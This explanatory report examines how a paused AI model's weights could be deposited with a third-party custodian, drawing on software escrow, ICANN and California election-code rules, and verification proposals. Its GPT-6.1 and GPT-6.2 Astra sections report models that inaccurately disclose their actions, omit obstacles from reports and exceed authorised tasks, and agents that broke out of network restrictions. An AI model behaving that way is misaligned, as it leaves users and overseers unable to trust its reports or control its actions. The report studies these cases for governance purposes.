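# Depositing a paused AI model's weights with a third-party custodian

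## What would be deposited, and what does it mean to freeze a model?

A model deposit is a form of escrow in which an AI developer gives a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a trained AI system, to a third party for safekeeping. The idea arises when a developer announces that it has paused work on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Outsiders then have only the developer's word for what the model was on the day of the pause and what has happened to it since. Under a deposit, a regulator or another custodian would hold the model or a copy of it, and would return it, open it or hand it over only on conditions that both sides had agreed in advance.

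No developer is publicly known to have deposited a paused frontier model, and nobody appears to have published a full design for doing so. But software companies have long placed source code in escrow for their customers, and researchers have proposed outside custody of model weights for other purposes. How a deposit would work for a paused model has to be inferred from those cases, and some of the inferences, such as the storage calculations, are much firmer than the rest.

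### Weights, checkpoints and optimizer state

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small body of code that combines them with whatever the user types. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper on openly released models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input, and distinguishes them from the training data and the code architecture. A custodian who wants to run the model needs the weights and the code that runs them, including the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. The custodian would need the training data only to rebuild the model from scratch or to check how the developer made it.

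Training sets a model's weights. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this a huge number of times. Because a run can last for months and machines fail, developers save the weights at intervals, and each save is called a checkpoint. A paused model is therefore one checkpoint in a series, and a deposit agreement would have to specify which one.

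A checkpoint that a developer means to train further usually includes the optimizer state. The optimizer is the part of the training program that sets the size of each change to the weights. Common optimizers, those in the Adam family, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (which measure how a small change in the weight would affect the error) and one of the squares of those gradients. With these averages, the position in the training data and a few settings, a developer can resume a run where it stopped. The developer can still continue training without them, so removing the optimizer state does not freeze the model. The optimizer has to rebuild its averages, which takes some time and may make training unstable for a while.

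Whether a deposit should include the training state depends on what the deposit is for. Someone who only wants to see how the model behaved on a given date doesn't need it. It matters if the custodian may one day have to return the run so that training can resume, or if an inspector wants to know at what point in training the developer stopped.

### Fixing the contents with a hash

A developer can also bind itself to a particular file without showing it to anyone. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint. If a developer publishes the fingerprint on the day of the pause, anyone who later receives a file can compute its fingerprint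 and check whether the two match. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the developer can no longer swap in another file unnoticed.

There is a catch in the word "file". The fingerprint binds the exact bytes and has no connection to the model's behaviour, so the same weights saved in a different order, or rounded to a lower precision, will fail to match. The parties would have to fix the file format before anyone computed anything. A hash commitment also leaves the developer free to lose the file or to refuse to produce it, and this is the main reason for wanting a deposit on top of the hash. (Neither of them shows that the file is the model the developer actually tested, which takes other methods.)

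### How large a deposit would be

An illustrative model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Developers commonly run a model with each weight stored in two bytes. During training, they typically also keep a more precise copy at four bytes per weight, and the optimizer's two running averages each take another four bytes per weight.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1.05 trillion parameters |
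|---|---|---|
| Weights as used to run the model | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| More precise copy of the weights, for training | 4 | 4.2 TB |
| Running average of the gradients | 4 | 4.2 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4.2 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14.7 TB |

Some developers store each weight in a single byte, which would bring the first row down to about 1 TB, and some also compress the optimizer state, but only the order of magnitude matters here. The weights alone fit on a pocket-sized portable drive, and the whole checkpoint fits on one large hard disk. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, the weights would take about 28 minutes to transfer and the whole checkpoint a little over three hours. At two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly an ordinary price for cloud storage, keeping the whole checkpoint would cost about $300 a month. Daily checkpoints from a 90-day run, including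 optimizer state, would total 1.3 petabytes, which a commercial data centre can easily hold.

Storage is therefore no obstacle to a deposit. But a thief could carry the file as easily as the custodian could, and guarding it properly would cost far more than storing it.

### Pausing training, pausing deployment, cancelling a release

Developers and journalists use "pause" to mean several different things. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, helps separate them. It is about if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment, development or both until those safeguards are ready.

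The two delays can come apart. Under OpenAI's rules as the primer describes them, the company could deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below for risk after safeguards, but could continue developing models rated "high" or below. A model at "high" was therefore off limits to customers while its training went on. (OpenAI's practice has moved since. The system card, or safety documentation, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes at length, puts that model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it.)

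OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer. One of the large runs restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The pause therefore covered only some training runs, and it did not affect whether customers could use existing models.

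| What the developer announces | What stops | What may continue | What a useful deposit would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Changes to the weights in the named runs | Other runs; use of existing checkpoints | The latest checkpoint of each run, with optimizer state |
| Pause in deployment | Customers' use of the model | Training; use inside the company | The weights that customers were using, with the code |
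| Cancelled release | The plan to offer one version to the public | Training from that version or its base; use inside the company | The cancelled version and the base model beneath it |

The Carnegie primer also raises the possibility that a developer should not "even store" a sufficiently dangerous model until it can protect the model from theft. Such a developer would have a security reason to transfer its weights to a better-guarded custodian, whether or not it also wanted to demonstrate good faith. But depositing an extra copy with a less secure custodian would increase the risk of theft.

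Strictly speaking, a model is frozen when nobody is changing its weights any longer, even if millions of customers are using it. A model that is never released to customers is not frozen while its developer is still training it.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that shelving a model can be very different from freezing it. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time, and to build it into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September the company said that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised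 without asking them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work.

At the time, OpenAI had also paused training of its most powerful models after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, so the two events were easy to confuse. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI called the Astra decision a separate case and hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model to build future GPT-6 models. A base model is the product of the long first phase of training. Developers then train it further, in a much shorter phase, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. OpenAI therefore cancelled one finished version but kept the base model, which is more expensive to produce, for reuse.

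On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model for users' hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg did not report whether GPT-6.2 was built from GPT-6.1's base model. That is plausible, because the two announcements came only seven weeks apart and OpenAI had said it hoped to reuse the base.

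GPT-6.2 Astra also has a fault close to one of those for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends) but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra descends from GPT-6.1, because two models from the same company, trained by similar methods, could easily develop the same fault independently.

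If OpenAI had deposited GPT-6.1 on 28 September, someone other than OpenAI could at least examine the question. The choice of checkpoint would have mattered a great deal. Before the cancellation, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, described GPT-6.1 as something OpenAI could train "largely within a week". This is an outsider's reading and may be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, a developer that handed over the finished version and kept the base model could quickly make something very similar.

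### Copy deposit and sole custody

When a developer says it has frozen a model, it is describing what it is doing with all copies of that model. Storing a checkpoint does not, strictly speaking, freeze the model, because the stored file would not change anyway. Each further round of training reads one file and writes another. A custodian can therefore vouch only for the copy it holds.

Sending a model's weights to a custodian makes a copy, and the developer's original stays where it was until someone deletes it. The custodian's receipt therefore shows only that a copy arrived, whereas a bank's receipt for a gold bar also shows that the depositor no longer has the bar. Özcan and colleagues make a related point about public releases, that once weights are out, people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely and no one can call them back. A developer who keeps one private duplicate can copy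 it just as easily, and the duplicate is as good as the original because copying doesn't degrade a model.

"Deposit" can mean two different arrangements. In a copy deposit, the developer gives the custodian a copy of the weights and keeps its own. In sole custody, the developer gives up every usable copy, so the custodian has the only one left.

A copy deposit gives outsiders evidence about a model. The public knows about GPT-6.1's faults mainly because OpenAI described them. With a copy, a regulator could repeat the tests, look for faults that OpenAI had missed or played down, and use the copy as a fixed baseline for later models. OpenAI could still resume training its own copy immediately. The arrangement has few drawbacks for the developer beyond the risk that the custodian leaks the file, and a developer could accept it during any of the three kinds of halt.

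Sole custody is meant to prevent use, and it requires much more of the developer than a copy deposit does. The developer would have to give up the copies on its servers, the backups, the neighbouring checkpoints and, as the Astra case suggests, the base model too. It would also need to show that it had not kept a copy, which is harder than making the deposit. And it may have good reasons to want the weights back. OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on GPT-6.1's base, which it could still have done after depositing a copy, but under sole custody of that base it would have had to ask the custodian for it first.

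## How does software source-code escrow work, and what carries over?

Suppliers usually give business customers software as object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read or change. They keep the source code, the version that their programmers write and edit. Raymond's *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* compares object code to a meal and source code to its recipe, which another cook would need to make the dish if the chef died. A customer that depends on a program therefore wants the source code in case the supplier goes out of business, but the supplier doesn't want to give away a valuable secret. Under escrow, a third party holds the source code and gives it to the customer only if certain things go wrong.

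Software escrow is common. In a poll of 174 technology and business leaders, 62 percent said their companies always or sometimes include escrow in software agreements. Iron Mountain, a records-storage company that sold escrow services, reported the poll in a 2009 press release, *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification*.

### What the three parties agree to

A meeting file of Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) contains an unsigned copy of Iron Mountain's standard escrow form. It accompanied a contract for IGT Global Solutions to license software to the state police division that oversees video gambling. IGT is the depositor, Iron Mountain is the agent, and the customer is the beneficiary, the party that may later receive the source code.

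The supplier and the customer also have a main contract, which sets out what the supplier must deposit and when. The supplier sends the material with a complete description, and must include the decryption keys for any files it has encrypted. The agent checks the delivery against the description by eye, tells the customer that it has accepted the deposit, and stores the material in a vault. After that, nobody can remove or replace the material unless the supplier and the customer both agree in writing.

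As the software changes, the supplier is supposed to deposit new versions. The agent doesn't have to request them, though for $450 a year it will remind the supplier at least every six months. Otherwise, the customer has to notice that the vault holds an old version. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)*, a guide from another escrow company, lists updates among the three most significant problems with escrow. Another is that the customer may receive the source code but lack the know-how to use it.

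For this reason, *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a drafting guide from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, recommends depositing everything a reasonably technical person would need to run, maintain and modify the program independently. That includes compilation instructions, build scripts (which automate the conversion of source code into a program), maintenance documentation and third-party software. The same standard would suit a model. An outside engineer should be able to load the weights and get sensible answers without the developer's help.

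The basic service is cheap, with Iron Mountain's listed prices totalling $4,575 for the first year, including set-up. But the contract only requires the agent to keep the material as the supplier delivered it. Apart from the initial inspection, the agent is not responsible for whether the deposit is complete or works, unless someone pays for a test.

### How much the agent checks

The form in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget file offers five tests.

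| Test | What the agent does | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| File List Test | Confirms that it can read the files, lists and classifies them, and scans for viruses | $2,750 |
| Level 1, inventory | Also looks for build and set-up documents, and lists the compilers, libraries and hardware that a rebuild would need | $5,250, or a quote for custom work |
| Level 2, compile | Recreates the supplier's development environment and builds the program from the source code | By quote |
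| Level 3, binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt program with the one the customer is using, looking for an exact match | By quote |
| Level 4, full usability | Installs the program and runs tests that the parties have chosen | By quote |

Only Level 3 compares the deposit with the software in use. A supplier could pass Level 2 by depositing an older version that compiles. That version could probably pass Level 4 too, because Level 4 covers the work of Levels 1 and 2 but not the comparison. A customer who wanted continuity might still find a working older version useful, but a working substitute would be worthless to someone who wants evidence about a particular model.

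Iron Mountain's own figures suggest that many customers could not rely on their deposits. The 2009 press release reports that 66 percent of deposits are incomplete and 92 percent need further input from programmers. Iron Mountain's *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report* says that over 76 percent of the deposits customers sent in for analysis were incomplete. The company was selling the tests, and it is hard to know how typical the tested deposits were. Customers may order tests when they already suspect a problem, which would inflate the figures. Even if the true rate is half what Iron Mountain reports, an untested deposit is a poor guarantee.

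A custodian of model weights could use the simplest tests almost unchanged, checking that the files open and that the tokenizer and the code needed to run the model are included. Level 2 has no practical equivalent because weights aren't compiled from source code. The closest thing to rebuilding them would be to repeat the training run, which would be enormously expensive and probably wouldn't produce exactly the same numbers. The custodian would instead have to run the model and compare it with the one in use.

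### Release and disputes

Iron Mountain's form allows release in four situations: the supplier breaks the main contract so badly that the customer has to take over the work; it stops functioning as a going concern; a court or lender puts a receiver or similar official in charge of it; or it enters bankruptcy. The customer asks the agent for the source code, and the agent notifies the supplier within five business days. The supplier then has 20 business days to object. If it doesn't, the agent can hand over the code about five weeks after the request.

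To object, the supplier sends a signed letter stating that the release condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem. The agent doesn't judge whether the letter is true. It keeps the code until the parties agree, the supplier withdraws the objection, or an arbitrator or court decides. The arbitration is meant to be quick, with briefs of no more than 10 pages and a hearing of no more than two days, but the form sets no deadline for starting it, so a supplier can delay the release just by sending the letter.

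A customer that receives the code must keep it confidential and may use it only to continue getting the benefits the main contract promised.

Releases from escrow appear to be rare. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow*, cites this rarity and the short life of the software as reasons why escrow may be unnecessary. *Source code escrow*, a commentary by the law firm Fieldfisher, notes that court cases are rare too. Neither fact shows that escrow fails, because a supplier that knows its customer can get the code may take more care to honour the contract. Raymond observes that customers often want escrow partly for this leverage.

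One dispute that did reach court, in England, arose from a mismatch between two contracts. According to the judgment from the Royal Courts of Justice, FilmFlex provided film streaming to companies such as Virgin Media and TalkTalk, on a platform that Piksel had designed, built and maintained. NIPC Law's *An Escrow Case at Last* (2015) reports that FilmFlex appointed another firm to take over the work in November 2014 and asked for the source code, but Piksel refused. Piksel argued that the escrow agreement had replaced the main services contract and did not require the escrow agent, NCC, to release code when the customer changed providers. The judge found that the contracts gave FilmFlex a right to the code, at least by implication. Counsel's *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd* adds that FilmFlex could also require Piksel to have NCC's copy delivered.

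FilmFlex needed a lawsuit to establish this even though it had an ordinary commercial contract. A developer's promise to pause may be only a blog post. If the deposit agreement omits something the post promised, a court would have much less to rely on.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

Bankruptcy is an obvious reason to want escrow, but American law makes the outcome uncertain. When a company files for bankruptcy, a trustee (or the company itself, acting as one) manages its property for the benefit of creditors and can reject contracts that both sides are still performing. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), which Raymond discusses, a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence it had granted. The licensee lost the technology and could only claim money from the bankrupt company. The judges acknowledged that their ruling might discourage businesses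 from dealing with companies in financial trouble, but they thought the statute required it.

In 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a licensee keep its rights to the intellectual property after the licence is rejected in bankruptcy, if it goes on paying royalties. The licensee also keeps its rights under agreements supplementary to the licence, and Iron Mountain's form states that the escrow agreement is supplementary.

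Some risk remains because a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars others from taking the company's property without the court's permission, and a court may count the escrowed code as company property. The Bankruptcy Code also restricts clauses that take effect merely because a party has filed for bankruptcy. Raymond quotes lawyers who, before the 1988 change, advised customers to make release depend instead on a practical failure, such as the end of maintenance. Iron Mountain's form lists both bankruptcy and practical failures as release conditions.

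If the developer of a paused model went bankrupt, the deposit would be harder to protect. Section 365(n) protects licensees, and a regulator or rival developer would normally have no licence to the model. The weights might be the bankrupt company's most valuable asset, so the trustee would have good reason to demand them back and sell them. A government agency might be able to rely on the exception that lets authorities keep enforcing regulations during a bankruptcy, but a private custodian probably couldn't unless a statute protected the deposit. If the developer had deposited only a copy, the trustee could sell the developer's own copy instead, and the buyer might not be bound by the promise to pause.

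### Escrow that a public authority requires

Private customers choose escrow to protect themselves, but public authorities sometimes require it of a whole industry. The authorities' rules are closer to what a deposit of a paused model would need.

California has required escrow for vote-counting source code since 1995, and the California Secretary of State's *Escrow Source Code* (2014) records a proposal to extend the rules to other election software. The version in the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* bars counties from using a voting system unless the vendor has placed its source code in an approved facility. The stated purposes include protecting the integrity of elections and keeping a record of every version of the code and every application to see it. The last purpose listed is continuity for the customer.

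California certifies each escrow company and can inspect its premises without notice. Neither the company nor the vendor may hold a financial interest in the other. A county may not store its own source code. Once a county has used a system in an election, nobody may alter the deposited code, and the vendor has to open a new escrow for any changed version. The California Code of Regulations also requires the escrow company to keep its records for 22 months after any election in which a county used the code. If someone contests the result or prosecutors bring a case over fraudulent use of the system, the code has to stay in the facility at least that long.

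Access to the code is limited. A court can order it during an investigation or prosecution, and must name each person who may look at the code. The Secretary of State can step in if the escrow company fails in its duties, or can audit the code for cause to verify its contents. The escrow company has no duty to verify anything, which is surprising given what Iron Mountain found in its commercial deposits.

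Escrow deposits are tested more strictly for domain names. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, requires each registry (the company that keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com) to put its data in escrow. Under ICANN's (2026) agreement with Verisign for the .web ending, Verisign must deposit a full copy every Sunday and at least the day's changes on the other six days. It encrypts each file so that only the escrow agent can read it, and adds a digital signature that shows who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. Within 24 hours, the agent must check the signature, format and completeness and report the result to ICANN.

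The agreement treats a bad deposit as a breach in its own right. If ICANN hears nothing from the agent within five days of a due date, it gives notice. If seven more days pass without a verified deposit, ICANN can demand everything the agent holds, and the agent has 24 hours to deliver it. Release can therefore come as little as 13 days after a missed deposit. Release can also follow five missed or faulty weekday deposits in a month, bankruptcy, or the end of the registry agreement. ICANN only has to state in writing that one of these events has occurred, and the escrow requirements give the registry no equivalent of the blocking letter in Iron Mountain's form.

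ICANN's scheme was less clear at first. ICANN's *Data Escrow Report* (2007) said that no ICANN document defined the purpose of the escrow, though the data could help a successor restore a failed registry. That purpose is still continuity. But ICANN's position is a useful model for a regulator, because ICANN must approve both the agent and the contract, and it has rights under the contract even though only the registry and the agent sign it.

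### Checking machines in the field

California's escrow facility gives the state direct access to the exact versions of software that it has approved, according to the California Secretary of State's *Escrow Facility Approval*. The state can therefore check the machines that counties use against an official copy, a purpose that most commercial escrow does not serve.

The comparison works like Iron Mountain's Level 3 test. An official compiles the approved source code with the original compiler and settings, then computes a hash of the resulting program. Someone then copies the program from a machine in a county warehouse and computes its hash. If the hashes match, the machine holds the approved program. If they differ, the cause may be tampering, an unapproved update or just a date stamp that the compiler inserted, so someone has to find the cause. The checker should read the machine's storage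 directly, because a compromised machine could report a false hash.

The deposit helps because the escrow company received it before any dispute began. An official who had to ask the vendor for a reference copy after a suspicious election could not rule out that the vendor had altered it.

For a paused model, depositing a reference copy is easier than checking whether a running model matches it. An inspector can examine a voting machine in person, but a frontier model runs in data centres that the developer controls or rents, and outsiders see only its answers. Checking that the files match exactly would require access to those servers. Without it, an inspector could only compare answers, which gives statistical evidence at best.

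California also has leverage that a regulator might lack during a pause, because a vendor that doesn't deposit its source code can't sell to the state's counties. A developer that has paused a model isn't asking to use it, so the regulator would need to withhold something else, such as permission to release the developer's next model.

### Which terms carry over

Much of the paperwork of software escrow would suit a paused model. The terms on the beneficiary's access would not, because a software customer wants to receive the source code, while the public usually wants the weights to stay with the custodian.

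| Term | Software escrow | Deposit of a paused model | What to do with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents and receipt | Supplier describes the files; agent confirms that it has them | The same, with a hash commitment | Keep |
| Removal | Supplier and customer must both consent | Developer and an independent party must both consent | Keep, with a different second party |
| Updates | Supplier adds new versions | The paused checkpoint stays fixed; later versions go in separately | Adopt California's rule |
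| Testing | Optional; customer orders it | Compulsory; custodian reports the result | Adopt ICANN's rule, with new tests |
| Release | Supplier fails or stops maintaining the software | Events that bear on the pause | Rewrite |
| Objection | Supplier's letter blocks release | An outsider decides by a deadline | Rewrite |
| End of the contract | Agent returns or erases the deposit unless the parties arrange otherwise | Deposit stays until an independent party consents | Rewrite |
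| Supplier's own copy | Supplier keeps and uses it | Developer gives it up, if the aim is sole custody | Write from scratch |

A software customer already has the working program and wants the source code to repair it. Users of a frontier model usually have only online access. Anyone who received the weights, with enough hardware and the code to run them, would have the whole product. Releasing a model's weights is therefore a far more drastic step than releasing the source code of most software, and an agreement might reasonably let an inspector examine the weights on the custodian's premises without ever releasing them.

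The choice of beneficiary also affects how closely the deposit is watched. A software customer monitors its own deposit because its business depends on it. Individual members of the public have no such stake, and they could not enforce an agreement based on Iron Mountain's form, which limits its benefits to the signatories. A rival developer that had paused its own work would watch closely, but it would also want the weights. If proof of cheating entitled it to receive them, the remedy would give a second company a model that was supposed to stay out of use. It would be better to give rivals and the public a right to know that the deposit exists, whether it has passed its tests, and whether anyone has asked to open it. The regulator or another neutral body could hold the power to act. California's record of access requests and ICANN's daily reports are precedents for providing this kind of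 information, though neither was designed for rivals.

Existing software escrow contracts have almost no terms for sole custody, in which the custodian holds the only copy. Iron Mountain's form requires at least one copy in the vault and places no limit on copies elsewhere. California freezes the deposited code while the vendor keeps developing its own. The pattern is the same for hosted software, which customers use over the internet as they use a frontier model. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* has the supplier deposit access credentials along with the code so that the service can continue. A developer that wanted to give up its own ability to run a model would have to negotiate those terms without a precedent from software.

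The security and liability terms would also need replacing. California's rules specify humidity between 35 and 45 percent but require only "controlled and restricted access" to keep out intruders. Iron Mountain's form generally caps the agent's liability at one year's fees, a few thousand dollars at the listed prices, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. That cap may be tolerable for a gambling system's source code, but a developer could hardly accept it for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. It also would not help members of the public whom a thief might harm by using the weights.

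A custodian can also be sold. NCC Group's *Escrow Verification Services* announces that NCC has acquired Iron Mountain's escrow business, so a customer that chose one company as its agent could end up with another. For ordinary software this is a nuisance at most. With a paused frontier model, the buyer could be a company with an interest in the model, so the agreement should give the developer and the regulator a veto over any sale of the custodian.

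## Who has proposed outside custody of model weights, and what has been done?

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed that a developer deposit a paused model's weights with a third party. People who write about pausing AI development usually ask only for the right to inspect or test a model that stays with its developer. The closest proposals for custody come from papers on training data, arms control and chip design.

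### What proposals for a pause ask for

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, they agree among themselves to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

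The shared auditor would be a natural custodian, because several competitors would already have agreed to trust it. It would need only access to test a model, but custody would become useful when a developer asked to resume. The auditor would then want to know whether the model that now passes is a repaired version of the one that failed or something else. It could investigate that properly only if someone other than the developer had kept the failed version.

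The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group, has proposed an international agreement against building superintelligence too early, outlined in its *Summary*. Anyone planning a training run above a certain size would have to report the code, the data and the expected amount of computation to an international body, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run. The body could ask for model data at particular checkpoints and pause the run if the findings alarmed it. To limit leaks, its staff might review data in person at the training facility. Inspectors would then take nothing away, so the obvious place to keep a half-trained model after a pause would be the building where it was trained.

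AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several ways to slow AI development. In one, companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A company could prove that a model was old enough by depositing it at the end of training, but publishing a hash of the weights at that point would prove the date just as well and cost almost nothing. The deposit would be useful only if an inspector also had to compare the old model with the one the company was actually using.

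### Proposals made for other purposes

Some technical papers describe arrangements closer to custody. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public body that would hold copies of developers' weights to check which data went into them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a neutral computing cluster where inspectors could verify a training run without seeing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar facility for use between rival states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) covers "model locking", in which the developer keeps encrypted weights and an outside body controls the key.

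| Proposal | Who holds the weights | What the outsider receives | Who can use the model | What it is meant to show or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust (Chan and colleagues) | Developer and trust | Encrypted checkpoints and training records | Developer; the trust, for checks | Show that the model on sale is the one trained on the trust's data |
| Neutral cluster (Shavit) | Developer | Hashes, then a pass or fail | Developer | Show that a training run followed the rules |
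| Mutually trusted data centre (Scher and Thiergart) | Developer or data-centre operator | The result of a check | Developer or operator | Show that a state kept to an agreement |
| Model locking (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Developer, in encrypted form | Control of the decryption key | Developer, in authorised settings; others with approval | Prevent unapproved deployment |

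In every row the developer keeps a copy of some kind. Only model locking limits what the developer can do with it.

### A data trust that checks the deployed model

The data trust is mainly an economic proposal. It would collect training data from the internet on the public's behalf and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Developers could avoid paying by training on data they had gathered themselves, so the trust would need to verify that they had used only the trust's data.

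The developer would give the trust a series of encrypted checkpoints from the training run, each with a record of the data that produced it and extra information such as the optimizer state. The trust would test whether the starting weights were random, since a developer might secretly have begun with a model trained on other data. It would then repeat the training between selected pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and reject the developer's account if the results differed too much. Checking only a sample would avoid the expense of repeating the whole run, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had found a way of choosing the sample with a formal guarantee against cheating.

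Even a perfect check of the training would not stop the developer from secretly training the approved model further and selling that version instead. If the developer rents its computers, the trust could send their owner a hash of the final weights. The owner would refuse to run a model with a different hash and would report the attempt.

This works because the hash identifies the one model that the developer may run. Enforcing a pause requires recognising a model that the developer may not run, and a hash is nearly useless for that because the slightest change to the weights produces a different hash. A computing company could enforce a pause with hashes only by refusing every model that was not on an approved list.

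If the developer owns its computers, the trust could run secret inputs through its own copy of the model, send the same inputs to the public service, and compare the probabilities each gives to the possible next pieces of text. It would favour inputs unlike anything in the training data, because there is some evidence that different models disagree on those. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to their models' output to make copying harder, so the trust would have to ask for the details to allow for them.

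Chan and colleagues say that if only the developer has the final weights, the trust can do little to verify that the deployed model is the one it checked. This is the clearest published reason for placing a copy of a model with an outsider, and it also applies to paused models. If a custodian held a copy of a shelved model, it could give the same secret inputs to that copy and to the model the developer was selling. Closely matching outputs across many inputs would be strong evidence that the shelved model was back in use.

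A mismatch would prove much less than a match, because the developer might have trained the model further or might be using the original inside the company, where the custodian cannot send questions. If the public service returns only text and not probabilities, the custodian learns less from each answer and needs to ask more questions.

The encryption in this scheme protects the weights only until a verifier needs to use them. Chan and colleagues note that a verifier has to decrypt the weights to repeat any training or to run the model on secret inputs. They suggest that the trust do this work itself or give it to third parties legally bound to secrecy. Either way, someone outside the developer has a usable copy of the model during the check.

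### A neutral cluster that keeps nothing

Shavit proposes a system meant to let governments check that large training runs, including each other's, follow the rules, without making developers disclose their models or data. Each AI chip would occasionally record a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would store the full history of each run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, but would give inspectors only hashes of those files.

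To check part of a training run, the inspectors would supply the hashes to a computing cluster that both sides trust, and the developer would supply the files. The cluster would confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat a certain number of training steps from one checkpoint, and compare the result with what the chip recorded. The inspectors would learn only whether the developer had passed. The cluster would have no connection to the outside world and no persistent storage, so it would retain nothing. A third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it jointly.

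A regulator could examine a paused model in the same way, and many developers would probably accept this more readily than a deposit. The developer would bring the checkpoint, the cluster would confirm its hash, and the regulator would run its tests and receive the scores. The same cluster could hold the comparisons that Chan and colleagues describe.

But the evidence would stay with the developer between inspections, and the developer could lose it or refuse to produce it. Shavit replies that refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit. That is a reasonable answer for a company that expects an inspection every few months and wants to stay in business, but it is much weaker for one that has gone bankrupt or can plausibly say it lost a disk three years into a pause. Shavit does not combine the cluster with a deposit, but a deposit would cover those cases,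 and the custodian could open it safely in the cluster.

Shavit's chip records could also provide evidence of whether the developer has started training again, which a deposit cannot. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and they would need a much larger sample to detect a smaller run. Shavit considers a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each recording a hash about once every ten days. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year if the run used as much computation as he projects for a trillion-parameter model. They would have to examine about 24,000 a year for a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 1/400 as much computation.

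Those figures are a problem for anyone policing a pause. The Astra case suggests that a modest amount of further training could turn a shelved model into a product, and such a short run would be the hardest for inspectors to detect. Shavit's proposal also doesn't cover the copying of finished models.

### A data centre that rivals both trust

Scher and Thiergart ask how two governments, such as those of the United States and China, could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Like Shavit, they would have developers or data-centre operators keep a detailed record of every training run, including checkpoints. The record would stay encrypted except during checks at a data centre that both governments trust.

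They also estimate how long each part would take to develop. They rate the record as highly feasible and less than a year away, and the trusted data centre as medium feasibility and one to six years away, and say it might need new chips. These are rough judgements from November 2024, but the gap makes sense. Storing encrypted files is routine, but building a computer that two hostile governments both trust not to leak is hard. A custodian could therefore start accepting encrypted weights well before anyone had a fully trusted place to decrypt them.

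A national regulator dealing with a company in its own country might not have to wait so long, because it can fine the company or take it to court. Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, assume that a powerful state is trying to cheat. They also suggest low-tech substitutes, such as staff who live on site and have little contact with the outside. The risk of theft would not shrink, because foreign intelligence services would want the weights just as much.

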